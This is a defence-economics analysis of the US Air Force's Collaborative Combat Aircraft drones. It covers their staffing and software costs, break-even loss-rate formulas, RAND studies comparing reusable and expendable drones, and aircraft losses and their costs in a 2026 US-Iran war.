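Ten years is a reasonable guess for the CCA's service life. Sharp (2025), in *Ready Player None*, surveyed 38 experts from the Pentagon, industry and think tanks, and their answers centred on about that figure. Losey (2024) reported in *No 30-year-old drone wingmen* that the Air Force does not want to keep the drones for 30 years. A short life lets the Air Force replace old technology sooner, which matters more for software and sensors than for airframes.

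### Crews, bases and support

Early drones saved less on personnel than their supporters had hoped. In the CSIS study, an MQ-9 Reaper cost about as much in personnel per aircraft as an F-22 fighter, and the older MQ-1 Predator about as much as an F-16. To keep at least one Reaper over a target around the clock, a typical unit had four aircraft and 108 people, or 27 per aircraft. Of these, 49 ran the mission and 59 launched and recovered the aircraft near the war zone.

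The Air Force largely copied the Reaper's staffing from crewed squadrons, including the requirement that pilots be officers. The Army flew a similar drone with enlisted operators and more automation. So the Reaper's personnel costs partly reflect Air Force policy, and a more autonomous aircraft could avoid some of them.

The drones' personnel costs per flying hour were much lower because they flew so much. But commanders had what General Herbert Carlisle called an "insatiable demand" for drone flights, and use peaked at nearly 1,500 hours a year per Reaper, which left crews little time for training. The RQ-4 fleet was flying over 32,000 hours a year by 2015, but it didn't displace the crewed U-2, whose hours stayed roughly level. The Air Force got more surveillance per dollar but spent more in total. CNAS's savings depend on commanders leaving drones on the ground in peacetime, whereas they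 flew the Reaper heavily.

A drone can also need support that a fighter doesn't. Sharp's example is the Lightning Bug, a jet reconnaissance drone from the Vietnam War. Parachute landings damaged too many of them, so the Air Force used helicopters to catch them in mid-air. This worked 96.7 percent of the time, but by one estimate it accounted for half of the drone's operating cost. Moving 36 Lightning Bugs took nearly as much airlift as moving 72 F-4 fighters.

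The CCA avoids that expense by using a runway, but it then competes with crewed aircraft for space. Sharp modelled a war over Taiwan in which 500 CCAs operated from 14 bases, with no more than 36 at each. Every base would need fuel, weapons, spare parts and mechanics, and would have to share some of these with the crewed fleet. The bases are also likely targets for Chinese missiles, and host countries may want something in return for the risk.

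Human control also remains a cost. Unlike the Reaper, the CCA has no dedicated pilot on the ground, because a fighter pilot can command it in flight. Air Force and industry leaders say experiments show that one pilot can manage up to six with relative ease. However, *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that in December 2026 Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior acquisition official, warned of "a massive cognitive load" that was already overwhelming operators, and said the service had to make controlling the drones much simpler. If one pilot can handle only two CCAs, the same drone fleet needs three times as many fighters or other control stations as it would if each pilot could handle six.

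### The cost of autonomy software

A drone's software needs no practice flights, but programmers have to revise and retest it when an enemy changes its radars, jamming or tactics. A crewed squadron can adapt to some of these changes by briefing its pilots.

The Air Force buys the CCA's autonomy software separately from the aircraft. Shield AI and Collins Aerospace supply the part that carries out the mission. Separate contracts keep suppliers competing, and their products must fit a common architecture that the government owns. CSIS thinks this architecture could also make updates cheaper. Certifying that aircraft software is safe to fly is slow and labour-intensive, which discourages changes, but the CCA's design lets engineers update separate modules for sensors or tactics without changing the certified flight software.

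Nobody has published a figure for what all this will cost, and Sharp says the accounting is also unsettled. The Air Force wants to use the same autonomy in other programmes, so it has to decide how much of the cost to assign to the CCA.

Software costs, like other development costs, are spread across the fleet, so each aircraft's share is smaller in a larger fleet. If development and updates cost $300 million a year, an illustrative figure, each aircraft's share would be $2 million a year in a fleet of 150 and $600,000 in a fleet of 500. Over ten years, the share in the smaller fleet would total $20 million, two thirds of the price of a $30 million aircraft.

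### Plans for the CCA

The Air Force intends to fly its CCAs very little in peacetime. It chose Beale Air Force Base in California as the preferred home for a new kind of unit that will keep drones ready to deploy anywhere at short notice. The U.S. Air Force's *DAF begins ground testing for Collaborative Combat Aircraft* says the unit won't have to fly many daily sorties to stay ready. A spokesperson quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New CCA Unit at Beale Won’t Be ‘Schoolhouse’ to Teach Pilots* said the unit's staffing needs would be "an order of magnitude lower" than those of traditional fighter or drone units.

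General Kenneth Wilsbach told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the drones would be kept in "flyable storage", waiting in hangars and flying about once a month. He expected this to reduce maintenance and staffing and to make the airframes last longer. The Mitchell Institute (2021), an air power think tank, had similarly predicted that attritable drones in general would not need expensive depot maintenance.

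The idea appeals to planners because flying fewer hours saves money. In 2015 the F-35's managers planned on 250 flying hours a year for each jet, which would cost about $7.3 million a year at CNAS's rate of $29,000 an hour. A CCA that flew two hours a month would cost about $700,000 a year at the same rate. Over ten years the difference is roughly $66 million, more than twice the drone's purchase price.

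The real saving would be smaller. The hourly rate includes salaries and other costs that don't fall in proportion to flying hours, and a small drone should cost less per hour than an F-35. The calculation also assumes that the CCA replaces a fighter, which it doesn't under current plans. Fighter pilots would keep flying their usual hours, and the drones' upkeep would be an additional cost.

Past cuts in flying have had mixed effects on cost. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that operating costs for a large group of military aircraft fell by $2.9 billion between 2011 and 2020 after adjusting for inflation, largely because of smaller fleets and fewer flying hours. Maintenance costs still rose by $1.2 billion. The F-35's 250 hours were a cut from 300, but the services also decided to keep the fleet flying six years longer. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-35 Adding Years to Your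 Life* reported that the change added a net $35 billion to the programme's cost.

Some early evidence on staffing comes from an exercise at Edwards Air Force Base, where an experimental unit operated Anduril's YFQ-44A from a simulated forward base (U.S. Air Force, *Edwards hosts Collaborative Combat Aircraft exercise*, 2026). Anduril said the job took only "a handful" of maintainers with a few days' training, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force’s Experimental Ops Unit Flies and Maintains Anduril CCA*. This manufacturer's account of a short exercise with a new aircraft doesn't show how many people a squadron would need after months of combat flying.

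Wartime staffing is the main difficulty with flyable storage. A few mechanics can look after drones that fly once a month, but in a war the same drones might have to fly every day, and crews would have to load weapons and repair damage. The Air Force would then need extra people who already know the aircraft. It could keep them in the reserves or borrow them from fighter units, though those units would be busy too.

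Pilots will also need some real flying with the drones. *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (Stassis, 2026) reports former Air Force Secretary Kendall's view that simulations and exercises are key to building operators' trust in CCAs. The CCAs' first large exercise with crewed jets is Emerald Flag (Trevithick, 2026, *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise*). CNAS allowed for such exercises in its 16 training aircraft, but the Air Force hasn't said how many hours it expects these exercises to take.

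Sharp made the most detailed public estimate of the CCA's total cost. It covers 1,000 aircraft that each serve ten years, at three possible prices. Because the Air Force had released no operating costs, Sharp asked the surveyed experts how spending would split between acquisition and operation. The scenarios put operation and support at 40 or 60 percent of the total. Even at $9 million per aircraft, the fleet would cost $35–55 billion over its life, or $35–55 million per drone.

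Those totals imply about $21 billion or $22 billion for acquisition. The aircraft account for only $9 billion of that, and development for most of the rest. At $23 million per aircraft, which is closer to the Air Force's target, the same method gives roughly $60–90 billion.

Sharp's method sets operating cost as a share of the total, so a more expensive development programme raises the estimate for fuel and mechanics. The method therefore can't show whether flyable storage saves money. If the Air Force does fly its drones once a month with a tenth of the usual staff, operation and support could fall well below 40 percent of the total.

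Sharp found that in the most expensive scenario, the CCA's life-cycle cost was only 9 percent of the F-35's. But the F-35 figure covers about two and a half times as many aircraft, so each CCA costs about 22 percent as much as an F-35. If each F-35 also serves three times as long, the CCA in that scenario costs about two thirds as much per year of service. The CCA's cost advantage is much larger in the cheaper scenarios.

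In October 2026 Lieutenant General Linda Hurry, who heads the Air Force command responsible for maintenance and supply, said the service was "just starting to develop the sustainment framework for the CCAs" (Harper 2026, *Air Force starting to game out sustainment framework for CCA drones*). Her maintenance depots were about 2,600 people short, and the Air Force had a $14 billion gap in spare parts for the aircraft it already owned.

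## How loss rates and reuse set the cost of a sortie

Fighters and drones differ in price, running cost and length of service, but both fly sorties, so their costs can be compared per sortie. The cost of a sortie depends on the aircraft's purchase price, its running cost and the chance that it won't come back.

### The formula

Suppose an aircraft costs C to replace, the enemy destroys it on a share p of its sorties, and each sortie costs o in fuel, maintenance and crew time. On average,

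cost per sortie = pC + o

The first term is the cost of replacing lost drones. If an air force flies 1,000 sorties with drones that cost $30 million each and loses a drone on 2 percent of them, it has to buy 20 new drones for $600 million, or $600,000 per sortie.

The aircraft's average lifetime gives the same answer. If an aircraft has the same probability p of being lost on every sortie, and only combat ends its life, it flies an average of 1/p sorties, including the one on which it is lost. At 2 percent that is 50 sorties, and $30 million spread over 50 sorties is again $600,000 each. Individual aircraft vary widely around this average. Half of the drones would be lost by their 35th sortie, while 13 percent would survive 100.

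### The break-even loss rate

A drone is usually cheaper than a fighter but may be easier to shoot down. The useful question is how often an air force could lose the drone before it cost as much per sortie as the fighter. Setting the two costs equal gives

drone's break-even loss rate = (fighter's pC + fighter's o − drone's o) ÷ drone's C

This example compares a fighter that costs $90 million to buy and $200,000 per sortie to operate with a drone that costs $30 million to buy and $50,000 per sortie to operate. The purchase prices are close to those of an F-35A and a CCA at the top of its price range. The operating costs are only illustrative, because nobody has published a figure for the CCA. Sharp (2025) complained in *CCA Sticker Shock* that public discussion of the drone's cost covered only its purchase price.

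If the fighter is lost on 0.1 percent of sorties, replacements add $90,000 to the cost of each sortie, bringing the total to $290,000. That is $240,000 more than the drone's $50,000 cost per sortie before losses. Because $240,000 is 0.8 percent of the drone's price, the drone breaks even with the fighter at a loss rate of 0.8 percent. If the fighter's loss rate is 5 percent, its sortie costs $4.7 million and the drone breaks even at a loss rate of 15.5 percent.

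With these inputs, the formula reduces to three times the fighter's loss rate plus half a percentage point. The factor of three is the ratio of the prices, and the half point comes from the drone's lower operating cost.

| Fighter's loss rate | Fighter's cost per sortie | Drone's break-even loss rate | Part due to price | Part due to operating cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $290,000 | 0.8% | 0.3 points | 0.5 points |
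| 1% | $1.1 million | 3.5% | 3 points | 0.5 points |
| 5% | $4.7 million | 15.5% | 15 points | 0.5 points |

The comparison therefore depends mainly on operating cost when loss rates are low and on purchase price when they are high. Halving the fighter's operating cost would cut the cost of its sortie by a third at a loss rate of 0.1 percent, but by 2 percent at a loss rate of 5 percent. Raising the drone's purchase price by half would add $15,000 to the cost of its sortie at the lower rate and $750,000 at the higher one.

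This comparison assumes that a drone does as much on each sortie as a fighter, which often isn't true. The formula also doesn't include a cost for the fighter's pilot.

### Aircraft that wear out, and aircraft hit on the ground

At a loss rate of 0.1 percent an aircraft would last 1,000 sorties on average, and an attritable drone may wear out long before that. The Mitchell Institute (2020) described such drones as built for a finite number of sorties, with lives of a few years or possibly only months. If the design life is N sorties, the formula becomes

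cost per sortie = pC ÷ (1 − (1 − p)^N) + o

When losses are rare, the first term is close to C ÷ N, the price spread over the design life.

This correction can reverse the result when losses are low. The Air Force's scale for attritable aircraft stops at 100 uses. A $30 million drone that wears out after 100 sorties costs at least $300,000 per sortie for the airframe, even if the enemy never hits one. Operating costs bring the total to at least $350,000, compared with $290,000 for the fighter. The drone would have to last at least 125 sorties to match the fighter. At a loss rate of 15.5 percent, however, the average drone makes only six or seven flights, so paying for a longer design life would waste money.

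Aircraft can also be destroyed while parked. The Mitchell Institute expected the United States to lose more aircraft to missile salvos against air bases than to air combat in a war with China or Russia. These losses accumulate each day, regardless of how many sorties the aircraft fly. If the enemy destroys 1 percent of parked aircraft each day and a drone flies every other day, ground attacks add 2 percent of the drone's price to the cost of each sortie. That is $600,000 for a $30 million drone and $1.8 million for a $90 million fighter flying at the same rate. An aircraft that flies more often spreads this cost over more sorties.

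### RAND's comparison of reusable and expendable drones

An air force that chooses drones must also decide whether to reuse them. A reusable drone needs enough fuel for the return trip, a way to land, and people to collect and repair it. An expendable drone needs none of these, but every sortie uses up a whole aircraft.

*Comparing the Cost-Effectiveness of Expendable Versus Reusable Small Air Vehicles*, Hamilton's February 2021 RAND Corporation study for the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, prices expendable and reusable versions of a small jet. A larger aircraft launches the jet, which flies ahead as a decoy or jams enemy radars. Both versions carry 60 pounds of equipment and do the same job.

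| | Expendable | Reusable |
|---|---|---|
| Empty weight | 130 pounds | 230 pounds |
| Range | 470 nautical miles | 1,200 nautical miles |
| Flyaway cost | $364,000 | $496,600 |
| Combat loss rate | Every aircraft used once | 1 percent per sortie |
| Repair | None | 1 percent of price per sortie |
| Sorties per aircraft | One | One every two days |

The reusable drone costs 36 percent more, mostly because it needs enough range to fly back. Landing gear adds only 2 percent to its weight and cost.

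Recovery is the other large expense. The drone lands itself, and a crew of two with a truck can collect four a day. Hamilton counted $50,000 a year for each person over 30 years, even if the crew recovers only one drone in that time, because a force has to pay its people in peacetime to be ready for war.

If the force uses its drones on only one day in 30 years, the reusable version costs $2.5 million a sortie and the expendable version $1 million. The expendable drone's cost is well above $364,000 because the force also has to buy a reusable stand-in for crews to train with. The costs are equal at about five uses, and beyond that the reusable drone is cheaper by a widening margin.

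The reusable force's cost advantage becomes very large in a long campaign. Flying 200 sorties a day for 50 days takes 10,000 expendable drones, which cost $3.64 billion. The reusable force needs 400 initial aircraft and 100 replacements, which together cost about $250 million. Repairs and thirty years of recovery crews bring its total to roughly $450 million. That excludes training, which Hamilton assumed to be similar for both forces.

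### Why the threshold is 65 percent

When Hamilton raised the loss rate to 25 percent, the reusable drone needed about eight uses to break even. At 65 percent, the two versions cost the same in a campaign of about 50 days, and above that rate the expendable version was cheaper.

The price ratio alone would put the threshold at 73 percent, since $364,000 is 73 percent of $496,600. If replacements were the only cost, losing 73 reusable drones in every 100 sorties would cost as much as using up 100 expendable ones. The inputs in Hamilton's appendix account for the gap between 73 and 65:

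| Step, for 50 uses | Effect on the threshold |
|---|---|
| Ratio of the two prices | 73% |
| Repair after each sortie | −1 point |
| Recovery crews for 30 years | −3 points |
| Two aircraft bought for each daily sortie | −4 points |
| Result | 65% |

The last two costs are fixed, so they weigh less in a longer campaign. For each sortie a day that it wants to fly, the force has to buy two reusable aircraft and pay for a quarter of a recovery crew. Together these cost $1.76 million, about as much as 3.5 reusable drones. For n uses, the threshold is therefore roughly

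break-even loss rate = 0.72 − 3.5 ÷ n

This approximation ignores training and discounting, but it gives 2 percent for five uses, 28 percent for eight and 65 percent for 50, close to Hamilton's results. In a very long campaign it approaches 72 percent. It gives only 37 percent for ten uses, so the 65 percent figure doesn't apply to a short war.

Few air forces could keep up a campaign at 65 percent losses. Hamilton said that if losses stayed that high throughout a long conflict, the United States might be unable to carry out its campaign plan.

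### What changes RAND's result

Hamilton doubled the reusable drone's 36 percent price premium, then removed it, and found that this made very little difference. By the same approximate arithmetic, the break-even point stays between about four and six uses. But price has so little effect only when losses are low. In a long campaign, doubling the premium would lower the threshold from 72 percent to 57 percent, and removing it would raise the threshold to 99 percent.

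The heavier and more expensive a drone is, the fewer uses it takes to justify recovering it. Expendable drones stayed cheaper over many sorties only at an empty weight of about 10 pounds, and Hamilton doubted that anyone could build a militarily useful drone that small.

Reuse is much harder to justify if the drone has to be caught in mid-air, because the system would need more than 200 uses to pay for itself. Hamilton assumed that a C-130 transport aircraft could catch four drones a day, so one catch a day takes a quarter of a C-130. That share costs $16.8 million to buy and $1.9 million a year to run, or about $75 million over 30 years, while each reuse saves only about $354,000.

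Counting only the C-130's extra wartime flying cuts the cost of mid-air recovery about tenfold and lowers the break-even point to ten days. Hamilton included this case to show that it is misleading, since somebody still has to buy the aircraft and train its crew. He thought this way of counting was inconsistent with sound accounting and with American law on cost estimates. The Lightning Bug's expensive helicopter recoveries in Vietnam had already illustrated the problem.

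Loss rates rarely stay constant through a war. In another case they began at 90 percent and fell steadily to 1 percent over 14 days, as American forces destroyed the enemy's air defences. Expendable drones were cheaper if the war ended early, and reusable ones if it continued. On Hamilton's inputs, the reusable drone takes about two weeks to match the expendable one on cost because the early losses and fixed costs take time to recoup, even though the daily loss rate drops below 65 percent by the fifth day.

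Drones might speed up this decline. *Operating Low-Cost, Reusable Unmanned Aerial Vehicles in Contested Environments* (Hamilton and Ochmanek, 2020) considered replacing cheap drones in a network faster than the enemy could shoot them down, until the enemy ran out of interceptors. The preliminary research suggested this could work if the drones and their launches were cheap enough.

Hamilton found that using expendable drones in the first days and reusable ones later would save almost nothing, even with perfect knowledge of each day's losses and no cost for developing a second aircraft. In the falling-loss case, for each daily sortie, the mixed fleet would save about $150,000 over the first four days, out of roughly $5 million for the first two weeks. The force has already paid for its reusable drones and recovery crews, so leaving them idle for a few days recovers little of that money.

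If the technology will be obsolete in ten years instead of 30, the reusable drone's break-even point also falls, from five uses to about three or four, because the force pays its recovery crews for a third as long. The cost of the expendable option hardly changes, because most of it is spent on the initial stockpile. A small reusable fleet is also easier to replace with a newer design than thousands of stored expendables.

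### Bombers and cruise missiles

In 2012, Hamilton had made a similar comparison for RAND in *Expendable Missiles vs. Reusable Platform Costs and Historical Data*, between a new stealth bomber and a converted airliner that launched cruise missiles from a distance. The bomber cost $20 billion to develop and $600 million per aircraft, and it dropped 20 bombs per sortie at $50,000 each. The airliner cost $5 billion to develop and $100 million per aircraft. Its missiles cost $2 million each, and every strike took two.

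Each strike by the bomber saves $3.95 million in weapons, so the bomber wins if the war lasts long enough to recover its higher development and purchase costs. Hamilton's result was

break-even length of war in days = 3,797 ÷ strikes per day + 5.75

With the inputs given, the second term should be about 4.8. The calculation seems to leave out the cost of the airliners, which makes the bomber look slightly worse than it should.

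Cruise missiles would have been cheaper than bombers in Desert Fox, the four-day bombing of Iraq in 1998, when American forces delivered about 173 weapons a day. They would have been more expensive in the 1991 Gulf War, when B-52s alone dropped about 2,000 a day for 40 days. Hamilton calculated that for missiles to compete on cost in a campaign like that, the bomber would have to cost about eight times as much or the missiles an eighth as much.

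The model assumes that no bomber is ever shot down, which is an important omission for this comparison. A full load of 20 bombs saves $79 million compared with missiles, or 13 percent of the bomber's price. Once development and the initial fleet are paid for, the bomber therefore stays cheaper as long as the enemy destroys it on fewer than 13 percent of its sorties. If missiles cost $250,000 each, an eighth of the original price, that threshold falls to 1.5 percent.

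An older Air Force analysis, described in GAO's *Cruise Missiles* (1995), did include losses. The service estimated the cost of destroying six kinds of target in a hypothetical war in Southwest Asia, counting weapons, lost aircraft, and support from tankers and jammers. A Tomahawk cruise missile cost $1.8 million and a laser-guided bomb $60,000. Attacking a power plant cost about 88 percent less with the F-117A stealth aircraft than with Tomahawks, and about 80 percent less with the F-15E. The F-15E's cost per target was therefore about two thirds higher than the F-117A's, which Air Force officials attributed to the stealth aircraft's lower losses.

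The analysis put no value on crews killed or captured, which favoured the aircraft, but it also left out the cost of operating the ships that launch Tomahawks. Support can be a large part of a crewed sortie's cost. In June 1993 the Navy fired 23 Tomahawks at Iraq's intelligence headquarters, and its planners told GAO that a carrier raid could have needed 40 to 45 aircraft. American leaders chose missiles because they didn't want to risk any crews. A reusable drone might have avoided that risk while dropping bombs much cheaper than Tomahawks.

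### Cheap one-way drones

The case for reuse is much weaker when the alternative is the one-way attack drones now in use. RAND's small expendable jet cost $364,000 and its cruise missile $2 million, while the American LUCAS drone costs about $35,000.

A reusable drone still uses up a bomb on each target. Suppose it costs $20 million to buy and $50,000 a sortie to operate, and drops four $50,000 bombs, each of which does the work of one expendable weapon. Its break-even loss rate is

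(4 × (price of expendable weapon − price of bomb) − o) ÷ C

| Alternative to each bomb | Reusable drone's break-even loss rate |
|---|---|
| $2 million cruise missile | 39% |
| $250,000 missile | 3.8% |
| $35,000 one-way drone | None; the reusable drone always costs more |

The reusable drone can't be cheaper in the last case because each bomb costs more than a whole LUCAS. Cheaper bombs would help, but even free ones would save only $140,000 a sortie. After $50,000 in operating costs, the remaining $90,000 would cover a loss rate of just 0.45 percent. The comparison applies only to targets that a LUCAS can reach and destroy with its small warhead.

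Reuse makes more sense when a drone carries expensive equipment that can fly again, such as a jammer or radar, rather than a warhead. RAND estimates that the 60 pounds of electronics account for $156,000 of the expendable drone's price, or more than two fifths.

The difficulty of supplying and protecting forward bases is another argument for expendable drones. *The big question over fighter-like drones* (2025), in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's The Strategist, notes that the first CCAs are about the size of a small 1950s jet fighter and that their limited range would tie them to forward bases, which the Air Force would have to supply and protect. In a Mitchell Institute exercise on supporting CCAs in the Western Pacific, the teams playing the American side asked for far more expendable systems than recoverable ones, partly because expendable systems were easier to supply.

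One alternative in the article is the British StormShroud, a propeller drone that crews launch from a portable catapult to jam radars ahead of an attack. The enemy might shoot down every drone, but the mission would still succeed if the attacking aircraft got through.

RAND's finding that favours reuse depends on the assumption that two people and a truck can recover four drones a day. In that model, each additional $354,000 of standing cost per daily sortie raises the break-even point by one use. An aircraft that needs a defended air base could have far higher standing costs, but it would also cost much more to replace. A $30 million CCA is hard to justify as expendable, however much its base costs.

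Tirpak's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft Missions Come into Focus* reports that Air Force Secretary Troy Meink wanted the second batch of CCAs to cost perhaps half as much as the first. Industry officials said that price would buy something more like a reusable cruise missile. At $15 million, the drone in the first example could be lost on 31 percent of sorties, instead of 15.5 percent, when the fighter's loss rate was 5 percent. But if the cheaper design is less stealthy and the enemy shoots it down more than twice as often, the replacement cost per sortie goes up.

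### Why an uncertain loss rate matters more than an uncertain price

The formula multiplies price by loss rate, so doubling either doubles the cost of replacements. Planners have more trouble with the loss rate, because they know much less about it than about the price.

Estimates of the CCA's price have ranged sixfold, from $5 million to $30 million, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. A production contract narrows that range considerably. Loss rates can differ far more between a quiet patrol and the first night of a major war, and in Hamilton's falling-loss case they changed ninetyfold within two weeks. For a $30 million drone with operating costs of $50,000 per sortie and a loss rate of 5 percent, a 20 percent error in the price puts the cost of a sortie between $1.25 million and $1.85 million. If the price is fixed at $30 million but the loss rate could be anywhere from 1 to 15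 percent, the cost ranges from $350,000 to $4.55 million.

The enemy can also change the loss rate by moving its missiles or buying more of them. Commanders affect it too. If they send drones on missions they consider too dangerous for pilots, the drones will have a higher recorded loss rate even if they are no easier to shoot down. A fair comparison therefore needs the loss rates of both aircraft on the same mission. In dangerous airspace, the $30 million drone costs less per sortie than the $90 million fighter if its loss rate is less than about three times the fighter's.

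Testing can't quickly show whether a drone's loss rate is low enough to break even. If a drone flies 100 combat sorties without a loss, its true loss rate could still be as high as 3 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. Showing that the rate is below the 0.8 percent break-even point in the first example would take about 370 sorties without a loss, all against similar defences.

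## Losses in recent wars and how fast aircraft are replaced

The war between the United States and Iran has produced the best public record of how drones and crewed aircraft fare against the same enemy. The American operation, Epic Fury, began on 28 February 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, lists 81 American aircraft as lost or damaged. At least 45 are MQ-9 Reaper drones, about a quarter of the fleet.

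### Destroyed and damaged aircraft

The total of 81 includes both destroyed aircraft and damaged ones that soon flew again. Of the 12 F-15E fighters in the total, for example, eight had only light damage and returned to service. Friendly fire over Kuwait destroyed three of the other four, and Iran shot down the fourth. The table groups all 81 aircraft by what happened to them.

| Cause | Crewed, destroyed | Crewed, damaged | Drones, lost |
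|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy fire in flight | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Friendly fire | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Deliberate destruction by US forces | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Crash or other incident in flight | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Iranian attacks on air bases | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Reapers, causes not broken down | – | – | 45 |
| Total | 14 | 18 | 49 |

Iranian fire destroyed only three crewed aircraft in flight: an F-15E, an A-10 attack jet and an Apache helicopter. Nine others were lost to friendly fire or deliberate destruction. Iranian air defences probably shot down most of the lost Reapers, but communication failures caused some of the losses, according to Waje (2026), *US lost roughly 25% of its MQ-9 Reaper drones in Iran war*.

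Most of the damage to crewed aircraft happened on the ground. Iran hit five tankers and an E-3 radar aircraft at a base in Saudi Arabia, and eight F-15s and an A-10 at a base in Jordan. The congressional report lists the E-3 as damaged, although two publications called it a write-off, according to Air Force Times' *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged* (2026). The Air Force had only 16 E-3s before the war. US commanders responded to such attacks by spreading their forces over more bases, which makes them harder to hit but harder to supply.

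The Congressional Research Service's count nearly doubled in five months, from 42 aircraft in May (Scanlon, 2026, *US aircraft lost or damaged in Iran war nearly doubles*). Some of the increase came from better records. For example, the May list left out four helicopters that US forces had destroyed in April. About 21 of the 39 additions appear to be Reapers.

The October list takes its Reaper count from a press report of 13 August, so it omits any Reapers lost since then. It also predates the loss of an F-16 whose pilot ejected near the coast of Oman on 4 December. The US military is still investigating, but an American official told CBS News that a surface-to-air missile had probably hit the jet (Bickerton, 2026, *US F-16 crashes near Iran*). The F-16 brings the number of crewed aircraft destroyed to 15.

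### What the losses cost

The Congressional Budget Office estimated equipment losses up to 1 August at $1.9 billion to $3.3 billion, depending on what the Pentagon decides to replace. CSIS's *The War May Be Ending. What Did Epic Fury Cost?* gives a similar range of $1.8 billion to $3.5 billion. Its high estimate replaces each lost aircraft with the most similar type now in production, so a new F-35A replaces an old A-10. Its low estimate leaves out types the Air Force already planned to retire, such as the A-10 and the E-3. The range also reflects the assumption that repairing a damaged aircraft would cost 25 to 75 percent of the price of a new one.

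The Pentagon put equipment losses at $3.7 billion by 29 June, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Operation Epic Fury* (2026). That is above the top of CBO's range, though it covers a month less of the war.

Reapers account for a large part of the cost of the losses. They cost $30–50 million each, and Pandey's *US Lost 45 MQ-9 Reaper Drones In War* cites a Washington Post estimate of $1.3 billion for all 45. Replacing the four F-15Es with new F-15EXs at $123 million each would cost about $490 million. Although each drone was much cheaper than a fighter, the 45 drones together cost more than two and a half times as much as replacing the four fighters would.

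Equipment losses made up 5 to 9 percent of the Pentagon's total costs for the war, which CBO put at about $38 billion by 1 August in a letter quoted in Econbrowser's *CBO on Iran War Costs* (2026). The Pentagon estimated that the munitions it had fired cost $22.3 billion, six times as much as the equipment it had lost.

### Why these counts are not loss rates

Calculating loss rates from these counts requires the number of sorties, and no public breakdown of sorties or flying hours by aircraft type appears to exist for this war. If Reapers flew 2,000 sorties, losing 45 means a loss rate of 2.3 percent, or $675,000 in replacement costs per sortie at $30 million per drone. If they flew 10,000, the loss rate is 0.45 percent and the replacement cost is $135,000 per sortie.

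A rough lower limit for the Reaper's loss rate in this war is 37 aircraft per 100,000 flight hours. If the 45 aircraft lost were a quarter of the fleet, the fleet had about 180. If all of them flew from the first day until 13 August at the peak rate of earlier wars, nearly 1,500 hours a year each, they flew about 123,000 hours in total. The true loss rate was probably higher, because some of the fleet was elsewhere. CNAS assumed only three losses per 100,000 hours when it modelled peacetime accidents among naval fighters.

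Even exact loss rates for crewed and uncrewed aircraft would not make a fair comparison, because commanders used them differently. CSIS notes that the United States is much more willing to risk uncrewed aircraft than crewed ones. It sent Reapers where it would not send pilots, and the Reaper is a slow propeller aircraft that became famous in wars against enemies with little air defence.

Analysts therefore can't use the Reaper's record to predict how many CCAs an enemy would shoot down. The jet-powered CCAs are faster, and their autonomy should make them less likely to crash when the radio link fails. But the Air Force is buying them for a possible war with China, whose air defences are much stronger than Iran's, and commanders may send them ahead of the fighters into the most dangerous areas.

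Usable loss rates exist for some older drones. In *Are Expensive Droned Numbered?* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), Sergio Miller, a retired British intelligence officer, gives the losses and flying records of three British Army reconnaissance drones.

| Drone | Where it flew | Lost | Flying | Loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | Iraq, 2003 | 23 | 138 sorties | 17% per sortie |
| Hermes 450 | Iraq and Afghanistan | 9 | 86,000 hours | 10 per 100,000 hours |
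| Watchkeeper | Mostly outside combat | 8 | Just under 4,000 hours | 200 per 100,000 hours |

At the Phoenix's loss rate, a drone lasts six sorties on average. A $30 million aircraft lost at the same rate would cost $5 million per sortie in replacements alone. All eight Watchkeeper losses were accidents, yet the Watchkeeper crashed about 20 times as often per flight hour as the Hermes crashed or went missing in two wars. An unreliable drone can therefore be expensive to use even in safe airspace.

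The British Army also lost 13 of the 27 Phoenix drones it sent to the Kosovo war in 1999. Like the quarter of the Reaper fleet lost in the war with Iran, this figure measures the share of the force lost, not the risk of each flight.

### The cost of rescuing a crew

Iran shot down an F-15E on 3 April, which led to the loss of seven more aircraft. American forces recovered the F-15E's pilot quickly but took two more days to bring out the weapons officer. During the search, enemy fire brought down an A-10, whose pilot ejected over friendly territory, and damaged at least one rescue helicopter.

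Two MC-130J transport aircraft then got stuck at a rough airstrip inside Iran, and American troops destroyed them to prevent their capture. The troops also destroyed four Little Bird helicopters, which had no way of leaving the country without the transports (The Aviationist, *Congressional Report on Operation Epic Fury Lists 42 U.S. Aircraft Damaged*, 2026). Both The Aviationist and Bickerton place the transports and the helicopters in the same rescue. The episode, including the loss of the F-15E, accounts for eight of the 14 crewed aircraft destroyed on the October list.

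The operation also tied up a large force. President Trump said at a White House press conference on 6 April that 155 aircraft took part, and MiGFlug's *39 Aircraft Lost* gives the same number.

None of this would have been necessary if Iran had shot down a drone. The cost of a fighter sortie should therefore account for the chance of a rescue as well as the price of the jet. But most rescues in this war were much easier. The crews of the three F-15Es shot down over Kuwait and the pilot of the A-10 all ejected over friendly territory, and an uncrewed boat picked up the F-16 pilot at sea. Of the six fighters and attack jets destroyed by early December, only one had a crew that needed rescuing from deep inside Iran.

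A fair average spreads the cost of that rescue over all six losses. If replacing the seven additional aircraft costs $540 million, an illustrative figure, the average loss of a crewed jet costs $90 million more than the jet itself. For the $90 million fighter and $30 million drone compared earlier, this would raise the drone's break-even loss rate from 3.5 to 6.5 percent when the fighter's loss rate is 1 percent. The estimate depends heavily on a single rescue, so it could easily be several times too high or too low for another war.

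The CCA would avoid only some of these costs, because the Air Force plans to fly it alongside crewed fighters, whose pilots would still need rescuing if shot down. The savings come from sending the drone into the most dangerous airspace while the pilot controlling it stays farther back.

### Reapers over Yemen and the TB2 in Ukraine

The United States was already losing many Reapers before the war with Iran. When it stepped up its attacks on the Houthis in March 2025, it lost seven in six weeks, worth more than $200 million in total. According to Miller, the Houthis shot down 27 Reapers and older MQ-1s in the ten years to May 2026. Most of those losses were recent, as *US Lost 25% of Its Reaper Drones During Iran War* (DeCamp, 2026) counts more than 20 Reapers lost over Yemen in 2024 and 2025.

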